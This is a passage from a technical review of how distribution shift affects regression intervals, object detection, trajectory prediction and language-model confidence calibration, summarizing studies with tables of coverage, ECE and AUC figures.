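The density rule restored coverage on the synthetic datasets by withholding predictions for roughly those images that fell outside the training range. Under the variance rule, the network still made predictions for 97% of the cell images when about half the range was missing from training. This is direct evidence that a network's predicted variance does not always grow on unfamiliar inputs.

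On the real datasets, the density rule helped much less. It withheld estimates for 29% of the heart images, yet coverage on the rest rose by only two points. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that the rule's model of the features may be too simple for real images. Applying the rule to the Gaussian ensemble gave better coverage on the building images, 85%, but left 31% of them without an estimate.

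### Newer tests on engineering data

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target of 95% coverage. They tested each method without a shift, under a moderate shift in which the test data still overlapped the training data, and under a severe shift. In five of the severe shifts, an input such as temperature or ship speed was outside the training range. In the other two, the relation between inputs and outcome changed, once because of a new engine fault and once because the season at a pollution sensor changed from autumn to winter. The table shows average coverage for five of the methods and the average width of their intervals under severe shift, as a share of the full range of true values.

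| Method | No shift | Moderate shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost (trees that output a mean and a variance) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Conformal, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

The 2023 finding therefore still holds, for tabular data as well as images. Of the 12 methods, the 11 that always answered had average coverage of 40% to 75% under severe shift. The twelfth, a reweighted conformal method, mostly avoided the problem by withholding 85% of its answers. Gustafsson and colleagues did not test networks stronger than ResNet34, so their exact percentages may not apply to current image models. Lawal and colleagues used at most 3,000 training examples per dataset, which also limits how well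 their numbers generalize.

Coverage was lowest when the test data went beyond the training range. It averaged 46% across the 11 methods in the five datasets where this happened, and 81% in the two where the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. The tree-based methods' intervals contained the true value for only 2% to 4% of the buildings with more glazing and none of the yachts at higher speeds. Conformal adjustment can't fix this, because it widens the intervals by an amount learned from data where the estimates were still roughly right.

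The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were too narrow overall. Measured cases from the target conditions could therefore be enough to rescale them. Lawal and colleagues didn't test whether a rescaling learned from source data would work. Choosing a method's settings on source data didn't help under severe shift, because gains in validation had almost no correlation (0.04) with gains on the shifted data.

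Under a moderate shift, average coverage can hide a serious failure in one group. The ensemble's intervals covered 91% of cases on average but only 81% in the worst subgroup, which in several datasets was the one furthest from the training data. Coverage can also fall suddenly. The Gaussian process's intervals covered 69% to 74% of the pollution readings in each month from December to March, although tests on readings from before December had shown no sign of the problem.

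Even without a shift, intervals can be too narrow if the validation data are too similar to the training data. When Lawal and colleagues put readings from the same engines in both sets, the conformal intervals were 10% to 30% narrower than with separate engines, and coverage on new engines fell by one to six percentage points. A hospital with several scans per patient would have the same problem if it split the data randomly by scan rather than by patient.

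### Pretrained models

There is little evidence that pretraining on large collections of data makes intervals more reliable. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) tested models on predicting how strongly molecules bind to surfaces. After conformal adjustment, fine-tuned pretrained models were about as well calibrated as models trained from scratch. Pretrained models without fine-tuning were significantly worse calibrated because there was no suitable data for the adjustment. Data from the new task therefore mattered more for calibration than pretraining did.

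The choice of pretrained model can still affect the intervals. *ConformalMOS* (2026) estimates how listeners would rate the quality of speech. With a weaker pretrained model, its 99% intervals were much wider and still fell short of 99% coverage. The test did not involve distribution shift.

TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, can make predictions for a new table without further training. The paper *TabPFN* (2025) compared the network with a Gaussian process on synthetic functions of one variable. TabPFN had substantially higher coverage outside the training range. This result is encouraging, but functions of one variable are much simpler than patient records.

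### Adapting to new inputs without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the target conditions using only the new inputs. A common approach for classifiers is to change the network so that its class probabilities become more decisive. *Q-PART* (2025) points out that this doesn't work for a model that returns a single number, because it has no class probabilities. Its method, which estimates how well children's hearts pump, instead adapts with a training task based on variations in ultrasound image quality.

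Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, instead record the mean and variance of the network's features on the source data, then adjust the network until its features on the new inputs have a similar mean and variance. Matching every feature can fail, because networks that predict numbers use few of them. In a network that read digits from photographs of house numbers, the 2,048 features varied in only 14 independent directions. Many didn't vary at all, and the method failed because it divided by their variance. Adachi and colleagues therefore match only the directions in which the features vary most, with extra weight on those that affect the output.

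They report R², a skill score whose baseline always gives the average true value.

| Task | Shift | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a digit | House numbers to handwriting | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Age from a face | Noise, blur and similar damage | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Head angle | Men to women, or the reverse | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| House prices | Inland to coastal California | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The gains vary widely. A simpler method that only updates the network's normalization lowered R² on house prices to 0.32. For the digits, a reference model labelled "oracle" reached 0.87, so adaptation closed less than a quarter of the gap to that model.

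Matching features can also bias the estimates. The network's output is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, so if the average features match, the average estimates match too. At the cancer centre, perfect matching would make the estimates average 14 mm, although the lesions there average 24 mm. Adachi and colleagues assume covariate shift, which doesn't rule out this error because it allows the average outcome to change. The largest gain came on faces, where the researchers had damaged the images but the average age stayed the same.

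Repeatedly adapting a model can increase its errors. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) warns that errors can accumulate if the updates are too aggressive, and its method penalizes large changes from one day to the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists unreliable training signals as a weakness of adapting a trained model without labels. Even when adaptation improves the estimates, it may not improve their intervals, because a width learned before the adaptation reflects the old model's errors.

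### Safe intervals and useful ones

On ship turbine data under severe shift, the intervals from Lawal and colleagues' Gaussian process contained every true value but were twice as wide as the full range of those values. Choosing the settings on source data narrowed the intervals to 1.4 times that range and lowered coverage to 80%. For the conformal version, choosing settings this way lowered coverage from 100% to 54% on the turbine data but raised it from 25% to 72% on the building data.

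Intervals with equal coverage can also differ greatly in width. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports one test of TabPFN, without distribution shift, in which two conformal methods both covered about 95.5% of cases but had average interval widths of 1.9 and 22.1.

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines an interval's width and any miss into one number, and lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. For a 95% interval, the factor is 40 instead of 20. A 90% interval of 11 to 18 mm for a lesion's size scores 7 if the true size is 15 mm and 47 if it is 20 mm.

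*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) splits this score into interval width and a penalty for misses on a problem about buckling structures, again without a shift. With 40 training examples, a Gaussian process gave narrow, overconfident intervals and scored 1.57, of which only 0.04 was width and the rest was the penalty. TabPFN scored 0.66, nearly all of it width. With 160 examples, the Gaussian process's narrow intervals were useful, and it did better than TabPFN, scoring 0.06 against 0.16.

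The score doesn't replace separate figures for coverage and width. In Lawal and colleagues' comparison, NGBoost had the best average rank on the score under moderate shift because its intervals were so narrow, even though they covered only 81% of cases instead of 95%. That could be acceptable for estimating a building's heating bill, but a surgeon who uses the upper end of the interval to decide how much tissue to remove would probably prefer a wider interval that contains the lesion's true size more often.

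## Experiments that compare output types on the same inputs

A fall of 5 percentage points in accuracy and a rise of 0.4 °C in temperature error have no common unit, so it isn't obvious which is the greater loss. Finding which output degrades most under a shift requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the result.

### Three common scales

The simplest scale is relative error, which divides an output's error in the target conditions by its error in the source conditions. The skill score instead compares the model with a simple baseline, such as referring nobody or reporting the average lesion size for every patient:

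skill score = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error).

A skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the model removes. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that is worse than the baseline has a negative score. Another option is to add up the losses from the decisions that people make with each output.

The table applies all three scales to invented figures for a hospital with a new scanner. It assumes that each wrong referral costs €1,000 and that each millimetre of error in a patient's lesion size costs €20.

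| Invented example | Referral decisions | Lesion sizes | Output that lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the old scanner | 5% wrong | 2 mm | |
| Error on the new scanner | 10% wrong | 3 mm | |
| Baseline's error, both scanners | 40% wrong | 4 mm | |
| Relative error | 2.0 | 1.5 | Decisions |
| Skill score | 88% to 75% | 50% to 25% | Sizes |
| Added cost per 100 patients | €5,000 | €2,000 | Decisions |

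Each scale has weaknesses. Relative error exaggerates the losses of an output that was nearly perfect before the shift, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% wrong counts as a fourfold increase. It also depends on the choice of error measure. If every size error grew by half, the mean squared error would grow by a factor of 2.25, and by that measure the sizes would look worse than the decisions.

The skill score depends on the baseline, which a shift can change too. If prevalence at the hospital also fell from 40% to 10%, referring nobody would be wrong for only 10% of patients. The model, with the same 10% error rate, would have a skill score of zero.

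Costs are the most relevant scale for a hospital, but they depend on how the model is used. If surgeons used the sizes to decide how much tissue to remove, a one-millimetre error might cost €100 instead of €20. Errors in the sizes would then do twice as much harm as errors in the decisions.

### Temperature and precipitation from the same weather records

These problems also appear with real data. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) predicted both the air temperature and one of nine weather classes from the same records. The classes combine cloud cover with rain, sleet, snow or no precipitation. Each record had 123 inputs, many of them from physical weather forecasts. The training records came from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and the shifted test records from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July.

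For each output, the researchers trained an ensemble of ten models based on decision trees. Accuracy on the precipitation classes fell from 68.2% on familiar records to 46.7% on shifted ones, while the mean absolute error of the temperature predictions rose from 1.11 to 1.75 °C. The share of wrong classes grew by a factor of 1.68 and the temperature error by 1.58, so the classifications seem slightly more sensitive to the shift. But the mean squared error of the temperature predictions grew by a factor of 2.43, and by that measure they seem much more sensitive than the classifications.

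Measured by skill score, the temperature predictions appear to have held up better than the precipitation predictions. Always predicting the most common precipitation class would have been right for 37.9% of the familiar records and 30.0% of the shifted ones, so the skill score for precipitation fell from 49% to 24%. Malinin and colleagues give no baseline for temperature. If always guessing the average temperature gave the same error on both sets of records, that error would have to be about 2.6 °C for temperature to have lost as many points of skill. An error that small seems unlikely for records from several climates.

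Most of the fall in both outputs may not come from the shift. The researchers also trained models on wider sets of records and tested them on the same shifted records. The table shows the results for the ensembles.

| Training records | Remaining shift | Accuracy, precipitation | Mean absolute error, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Season and climate | 46.7% | 1.75 °C |
| Other climates added | Season | 50.4% | 1.69 °C |
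| Other months added | Climate | 50.2% | 1.60 °C |
| Both added | None, by the study's definition | 53.0% | 1.53 °C |

Even when trained on both additions, the ensembles were much less accurate than on the familiar records. Removing the shift recovered only about 30% of the lost accuracy on precipitation and eliminated only a third of the added temperature error. The rest of the decline presumably occurred because the weather was harder to predict. Compared with the models trained on both additions, the original ones made 13% more errors on precipitation and had a 14% larger temperature error, so the shift affected the two outputs almost equally.

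The two outputs responded differently to the two parts of the shift. The change of season and the change of climate each lowered precipitation accuracy by about 3 points. For temperature, the change of season increased the error by 0.16 °C, while the change of climate increased it by only 0.07 °C. The single models showed the same pattern. Testing only one of these changes could therefore have led to a different conclusion about which output was more robust.

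### Naming an object and locating it

An object detector chooses a class for each object in an image and predicts four numbers that define a box around it. In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) measured how weather and unfamiliar scenes affect the two tasks.

In one experiment, researchers cut about 25,000 training images out of photographs taken from cars in the United States, each with one main object, such as a pedestrian, bus or traffic light. They trained one network to name the object and a separate one of the same design to locate it. Then they tested both on ordinary images, on images with simulated rain or fog, and on images from other collections.

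The table shows results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three network designs in the study. Box overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

| Test images | Accuracy of the name | ECE of the name | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.011 | 0.858 |
| Light fog | 91.2% | 0.017 | 0.836 |
| Heavy fog | 83.0% | 0.033 | 0.784 |
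| Light rain | 85.0% | 0.019 | 0.823 |
| Heavy rain | 72.9% | 0.032 | 0.769 |
| German roads | 96.5% | 0.020 | 0.832 |
| Canadian winter roads | 92.8% | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Unusual vehicles and people | 89.5% | 0.057 | 0.817 |

Diet and colleagues pooled results from all three designs and conclude that heavy rain harmed naming objects more than locating them, while heavy fog harmed locating more. They attribute the fog result to the unclear outlines of objects.

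The figures for ConvNeXt-Tiny support only a weaker version of this. Heavy rain was worse than heavy fog for both tasks, and in both kinds of weather the relative error grew more for names than for boxes. But heavy fog and light rain lowered naming accuracy by similar amounts, 12 and 10 points, while heavy fog reduced box overlap twice as much as light rain did. The type of weather therefore affects the comparison, even if it doesn't change which output's relative error grows more in this network.

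The German images show a clearer reversal. They contain only cars and pedestrians, which the network had named correctly in 95.1% of the ordinary images. It named them more accurately in the German images, but its boxes became less accurate. Part of the difference could come from the labels, since the people who drew the German boxes may have followed different conventions. If so, the change of scenery would affect both outputs, but the boxes would also be subject to concept shift. The comparison for boxes is also less exact because the box results for ordinary images cover all seven types of object.

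The same table compares decisions with probabilities. Heavy rain caused far more wrong names than the unusual vehicles and people, such as concrete mixers and people sitting down. But the network's probabilities were better calibrated in the rain, where its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Its confidence stayed too high on the unusual objects. An ensemble of five networks and a version with dropout showed the same contrast.

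The two tasks also needed different ways of estimating uncertainty. Applying dropout only immediately after the part of the network that extracts features worked well for the names in most conditions, but Diet and colleagues advise against it for the boxes, which needed dropout closer to the output.

An earlier study, *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), measured both tasks with the same detector. The researchers collected video frames and their neighbours from up to about 0.3 seconds before or after. After four people checked that the neighbours looked alike, the researchers scored each detector on the neighbour where it did worst.

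They used mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. Detection requires the right label and a box close enough to the true one, while localisation requires only the box.

| Detector | Detection, original frame | Detection, worst neighbour | Localisation, original frame | Localisation, worst neighbour |
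|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 50 layers | 62.8 | 48.8 | 76.6 | 64.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, 101 layers | 63.1 | 50.6 | 77.8 | 66.3 |
| R-FCN, 101 layers | 79.4 | 63.7 | 80.9 | 70.3 |

Detection scores fell by 12 to 16 points. Shankar and colleagues write that scoring localisation alone did not reduce the drop, although their figures show drops 1 to 5 points smaller for localisation. Measured as the distance from a perfect score of 100, error grew more for localisation than for detection in the two Faster R-CNN models (about 52% against 36%), but less in R-FCN (55% against 76%). The only clear conclusion is that the detectors made errors in locating objects as well as in naming them.

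Scoring the worst frame also makes the drops look larger than averaging over frames would. If a model got a random 1% of frames wrong, about 18% of sets of 20 frames would contain at least one error. Worst-frame scoring is the right measure for a car that must not miss a pedestrian even briefly, but the average matters more for a system that combines many frames before it acts.

### Predicted paths

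The error of a predicted path depends on which of its positions one measures. Malinin and colleagues also trained models to predict vehicles' positions over the next five seconds, given the previous five. The training scenes came from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted test scenes came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, and some had rain or snow.

Each model predicted up to five paths. For one ensemble, the average distance between the true path and the closest prediction grew by 31% under the shift, while the smallest error in the final position grew by 39%. For another type of model, they grew by 26% and 34%. Error grew by a larger percentage at the end of the path than over the whole path, probably because an early mistake about speed or direction puts every later position further off.

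Which type of model did better also depended on how the researchers scored the proposed paths. The second type did better when they counted only its closest path, while the first did better when they weighted all the paths by the model's confidence. The second might therefore suit a planner that considers every proposed path, and the first might suit one that follows the model's confidence.

The models' uncertainty was also less useful for detecting shift in vehicle paths than in weather. With the best measures tested, the weather ensembles' uncertainty separated shifted records from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.80 for temperature and 0.84 for precipitation. For paths, the ensembles' AUC was 0.51 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the future movement of vehicles is uncertain even in familiar places, so high uncertainty is weak evidence that a place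 is new.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, raised the AUC on this dataset to 0.71, from 0.57 for the best earlier method they tested. They trained an additional network component to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half. Because the true second half is already known, they can calculate how strongly the component's internal values would have to change to improve the prediction, and they use that strength as the warning signal. The size of the prediction error was useless as a signal, with an AUC of 0.51. The method can detect a new city, but it leaves the original path predictions unchanged, so they are no more accurate there.

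### Answers that stay the same while probabilities move

If the margin argument is right, a small change in a model's scores will often alter its probabilities without altering its decision. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MM-SystemOneBias* on current models that answer questions about images. They compared eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer, with five general models that accept images and text.

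The tasks included judging whether a product has a defect and choosing the next step on a web page. For each of 5,323 tasks, the researchers changed the presentation or added text without changing the correct answer. The table gives averages for the eight decision models. The last two columns include only cases in which the model's answer did not change. A positive change in the Brier score means the probabilities got worse.

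| Change to the task | Answers changed | Average movement in probability | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in a new order | 10.6% | 5.1 points | +0.003 |
| New labels for the options | 5.9% | 2.9 points | +0.001 |
| One to four irrelevant facts | 8.7% | 4.7 to 4.9 points | +0.015 to +0.023 |
| A wrong answer attributed to someone else | 20.1%* | 8.9 points | +0.093 |
| A false description of the image | 18.8%* | 9.0 points | +0.068 |

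*Share of originally right answers that became wrong.

Probabilities therefore moved by about 3 to 9 points on average even when the answer stayed the same. After a false description, the probability moved by at least 10 points in 32% of these cases. A change that large could affect whether the bank in the earlier example passes a message to a human. The average movement over all cases is probably larger, since the researchers left out cases in which the answer changed.

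Probabilities can move without becoming less reliable. Reordering the options moved the probabilities by 5 points but hardly changed their Brier score, because movements in the right and wrong directions nearly cancelled out. Adding a correct judgement moved the probabilities by 7.5 points and improved the Brier score by 0.064. The experiment shows that probabilities are more sensitive than decisions, but not that they lose more of their value.

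The decisions weren't very stable either. Accuracy can hide this because answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong. When the options appeared in a new order, Qwen3.8-27B, one of the general models, changed 24% of its answers but lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. A company that looked only at accuracy would see almost no effect, even though the order of the options could change the outcome for about one customer in four.

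The form of the question also mattered. On a smaller set of 456 tasks, Li and colleagues asked the decision models directly whether the false descriptions were true, and the models rejected 86% of them. But when the same descriptions accompanied the original task, the models got 26% of the tasks wrong. Telling them to rely on the images and not on the unverified claim reduced this to 20%. A model may therefore recognize a fact in one answer and fail to use it in another.

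Ratings can be wrong in both value and rank order. LFM2.5-VL-3B, a small general model, rated image quality on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers relabelled the same five grades from −2 to 2, its ratings moved by 1.4 grades on average, and their rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.71 to 0.12.

### The worst shift depends on the measure

Another way to compare outputs is to ask which shift would harm each one most, instead of testing them all under one chosen shift. Suppose an emergency department has ten treatment places and 100 patients a day. On Monday nobody needs treatment, but the model predicts that 30 patients do, so its accuracy is 70%. On Tuesday ten patients need treatment, and the model picks ten but gets only five of them right, so its accuracy is 90%. Accuracy is lower on Monday, but only Tuesday's mistakes deprive patients of treatment, because five of the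 ten places go to people who don't need them.

In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) looked for such differences in US census data. Their models predicted employment or income, and an imagined authority in each state used the predictions to decide who should receive limited support. An algorithm reweighted people and states, within a fixed limit on the total change, to find the mix of people that gave the worst result by a given measure. The researchers then evaluated that mix by the other measures.

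The most harmful mix usually differed from one measure to the next. When the models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the shift that was worst for accuracy caused, on average, only 14% as much allocation loss as the shift that was worst for allocation. Even a modest change in the task, such as giving people different costs instead of the same one, could change which shift was worst. A stress test based on accuracy could therefore miss the conditions in which the allocation fails.

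These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often the measures disagree under shifts that actually occur. The algorithm also finds only approximate solutions, but on small problems it usually came within 20% of a standard solver's result. The approximation alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 14% and 100%.

### No fixed order of fragility

This evidence doesn't support a general ranking of outputs from robust to fragile. In the weather results, the ranking changes with the scale. It also depends on the shift. On German roads, the names got better while the boxes got worse, but heavy rain harmed the names much more than the boxes. A hospital therefore has to test each output under the shifts it expects, judging errors by their consequences in its own work where it can.

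The evidence is limited and uneven. In the weather and road studies, separate models produced the two outputs, so some differences may come from the models rather than the type of output. Shankar and colleagues avoided this by using the same detector for both tasks, but their detectors date from 2019 or earlier. Li and colleagues' study is the best guide to current systems, but it mostly covers changes in wording and presentation, and a change such as a new scanner could affect a model's outputs quite differently.

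## Language model answers, from multiple choice to long action sequences

A language model produces every kind of answer as text. It uses the text so far to compute how likely each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next, adds one token and repeats the process. The same model can therefore choose among four diagnoses, write a radiology report or book a patient's next visit. These outputs differ greatly in length, and in some, an early mistake affects everything that follows.

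### How one model produces different answers

The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token. If a doctor asks which of four diagnoses, labelled A to D, best fits a case, software can compare the model's probabilities for the four letters and choose the most probable one, as with an ordinary classifier. Typed decision models return such probabilities directly.

When a model writes a free answer instead of choosing from a list, the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, even if the answer is right. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% have a product of 36%. To avoid penalizing long answers, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, called token confidence, which is 71% in this example. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes alongside its answer, such as "80%".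 Agreement is the share of sampled answers to the same question that mean the same thing as the one given, such as 70 out of 100. Any of these measures can differ from the chance that the answer is right.

An agent also writes its actions as text, such as a command to open a patient's record. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then writes the next action, so each action depends on the results of the earlier ones.

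### Shift when the training data are unknown

Distribution shift is usually defined as a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained on. Developers of large language models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a question is new to the model or appeared word for word in the training text. Researchers instead change something they can observe, such as the subject, the language, the wording of the prompt or the date.

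Rewording a prompt doesn't change the right answer, so any change in the output comes from the model. But the right answer itself can change over time, which is called concept shift, for example if a medical society revises a guideline after the model's training ends.

Shift is easier to define for adjustments made after the main training. If developers fit a temperature on maths problems and then use it for history questions, the data used to fit the temperature is known exactly, even though the model's training data is not. Most of the experiments on confidence below involve this kind of shift.

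### The wording of the prompt

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters gave short answers to questions from four datasets and stated a probability for each answer. The researchers then calculated the token confidence of each answer twice, after the question alone and after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

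Their main measure is the ECE of the stated confidence minus the ECE of the token confidence, so a positive value means token confidence is better calibrated. With the bare question, the absolute difference averaged 0.304 over the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Switching to the original prompt changed the difference by 0.287, almost as much as the difference itself. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated.

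| Confidence | Average value | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Token confidence was five times as high after the original prompt as after the bare question, but the average ECE was nearly identical. Confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt, so the prompt's effect isn't visible from average ECE alone. The original prompt also considerably improved AUC, which here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

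The effect was smaller when the models were given a list of options. On the two datasets that Kim and Kang also tested as multiple choice, the difference in ECE moved by only 0.071, and by 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B, the one model with a large change. Comparing 0.071 with 0.287 exaggerates the benefit of options, because even the simplest multiple-choice prompt included an instruction to reply with only a letter. When the open-answer prompt had a similar instruction, the difference moved by 0.113. Accuracy also affects ECE, and it ranged from 65% to 96% in multiple choice but was only about half in open answers.

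A correction fitted under one prompt fails under another. Kim and Kang fitted a curve from token confidence to the probability of being right under one prompt, then applied it to the same answers under the other prompt. In all 20 combinations, this was worse than refitting the curve, and on average it raised the Brier score by between 0.05 and 0.15. A company that rewrites its instructions to a model should therefore recheck any confidence threshold it uses, even if its customers and their questions haven't changed. The models in the main test were small, but the effect was at least as large in versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters.

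### Confidence on new subjects

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a temperature fitted on one set of questions still works on another. They measured four models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and other subjects, and fitted the temperature either on the same kind of questions or on a general dataset of instructions and replies.

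| Model | Accuracy | ECE, no adjustment | ECE, temperature from similar questions | ECE, temperature from general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 66.8% | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna | 44.7% | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 | 59.7% | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 59.8% | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

Temperature scaling doesn't change the answers, so each model has only one accuracy figure. A temperature fitted on similar questions improved calibration for all four models, but one fitted on general data made Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than they were with no scaling.

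Jin and colleagues' method, CALM, retrains the model instead. It alternates between training the model to answer training questions correctly and training it to spread probability more evenly across possible tokens on held-out ones. After training on the general data, ECE fell to 0.105 for Llama and 0.082 for Mistral, but Mistral's accuracy also fell substantially, from 59.8% to 51.6%. A simplified version of the method gave Mistral a fairly low ECE of 0.092 with an accuracy of only 25.8%, about what guessing among four options would achieve. The full method's results for both models also varied considerably between training runs.

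For open answers, the researchers trained on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and tested on another, TriviaQA. They sampled several answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the size of each group as the confidence. Average ECE across the four models fell from 0.085 to 0.067 after the retraining, with nearly all of the gain coming from Vicuna and Mistral. Jin and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same or improved. The starting value of 0.085 is about half the average for multiple choice in the table, 0.171, but this doesn't show that open answers are more reliable, because the questions were different and agreement between sampled answers is often better calibrated than token probabilities.

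Label smoothing, an older technique that trains a model not to put all its probability on one answer, failed badly in the same test. Vicuna's ECE reached 1.0, which is possible only if a model is completely confident and always wrong.

### Training a model to state its confidence

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, before and after working through a problem. The training rewards the early estimate for matching the share of the model's sampled solutions that are right, and the late one for matching whether the answer it gave is right. All the training questions were maths problems. The table uses the late estimate and compares the smaller of two models, with 7 billion parameters, before and after this training.

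| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 76.1% | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| GPQA (difficult science, multiple choice) | 35.7% | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 62.9% | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |

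The original model answered only 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.72 implies an average confidence of about 77% if it was overconfident throughout. Its confidence had fallen far less than its accuracy. The training reduced the calibration error by more than half without making the answers more accurate.

On GPQA, calibration improved greatly but AUC hardly changed. The model became less confident overall, but its confidence still gave little indication of which answers were wrong. The change would help a user estimate the model's overall accuracy, but not choose which answers to send to an expert. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, improved on both measures, with AUC rising from 0.626 to 0.731 and ECE falling from 0.248 to 0.025.

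Good calibration on maths was a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. With one competing method, the larger model had an ECE of 0.023 on maths, almost the best result, but an AUC of 0.508. Its stated confidence was about 80% on every problem, which happened to match its accuracy. On SimpleQA its confidence was still about 80% but its accuracy was 5%, so its ECE rose to 0.756.

In another test of the smaller model, Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets of the two estimates. The swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than the intended one on maths (0.024 against 0.028), but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). Validation on maths alone would have led to choosing the swapped version, which did worse on all three other datasets. The maths results are probably a little too good, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which training stage to report.

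### New languages and no labels

A user may not have the correct answers needed to fit a correction to a model's confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) instead uses agreement between the model's own answers. The model answers each question in a calibration set twice, and the software records only whether the answers match. One such result gives little information about a question, but results pooled over several hundred questions show how often answers with a given token confidence match on a second try. This share becomes the new confidence. After calibration, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

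A more elaborate version replaces token confidence with a score learned from the model's internal values. The table gives ECE for both versions, averaged over up to nine reasoning models. The "other" columns show results when the calibration questions came from a different dataset or group of languages.

| Confidence | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Maths, other languages | Factual questions, same dataset | Factual questions, other dataset |
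|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, unadjusted | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token confidence, adjusted | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, adjusted | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

None of these methods changes the answers, so accuracy is the same in every row. Adjusting token confidence worked well within a dataset, but on another maths dataset it was worse than leaving it unadjusted. The learned score deteriorated less. It had no advantage within the same dataset, so again, results under the original conditions did not indicate which method would hold up better. Changing the language caused less deterioration than changing the dataset, perhaps because the questions in the different languages came from the same maths benchmark.

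Measuring agreement afresh for each question uses no earlier data that could become outdated, and its ECE hardly changed. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones far better than token confidence did, with an AUC of 0.836 against 0.655. The drawback is that it requires generating 100 extra answers.

Zollo and colleagues prove that with enough calibration questions, their adjusted confidence matches agreement, but they don't prove that it matches correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its confidence will be high. The proof also requires the calibration questions and later questions to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the "other" columns.

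### Numbers written as text

If each digit is a token, a model writes 14 mm as "1" followed by "4". The probability of the first digit should equal the total probability of all the numbers that begin with it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to a lesion size of 9 mm and 14% to each size from 10 to 14 mm. The first digit "1" has a total probability of 70%, so software that always takes the most likely token will write a number from 10 to 14, even though 9 is the most likely size. The process also doesn't account for how far apart numbers are, so a single wrong token can turn 14 into 15 or 94.

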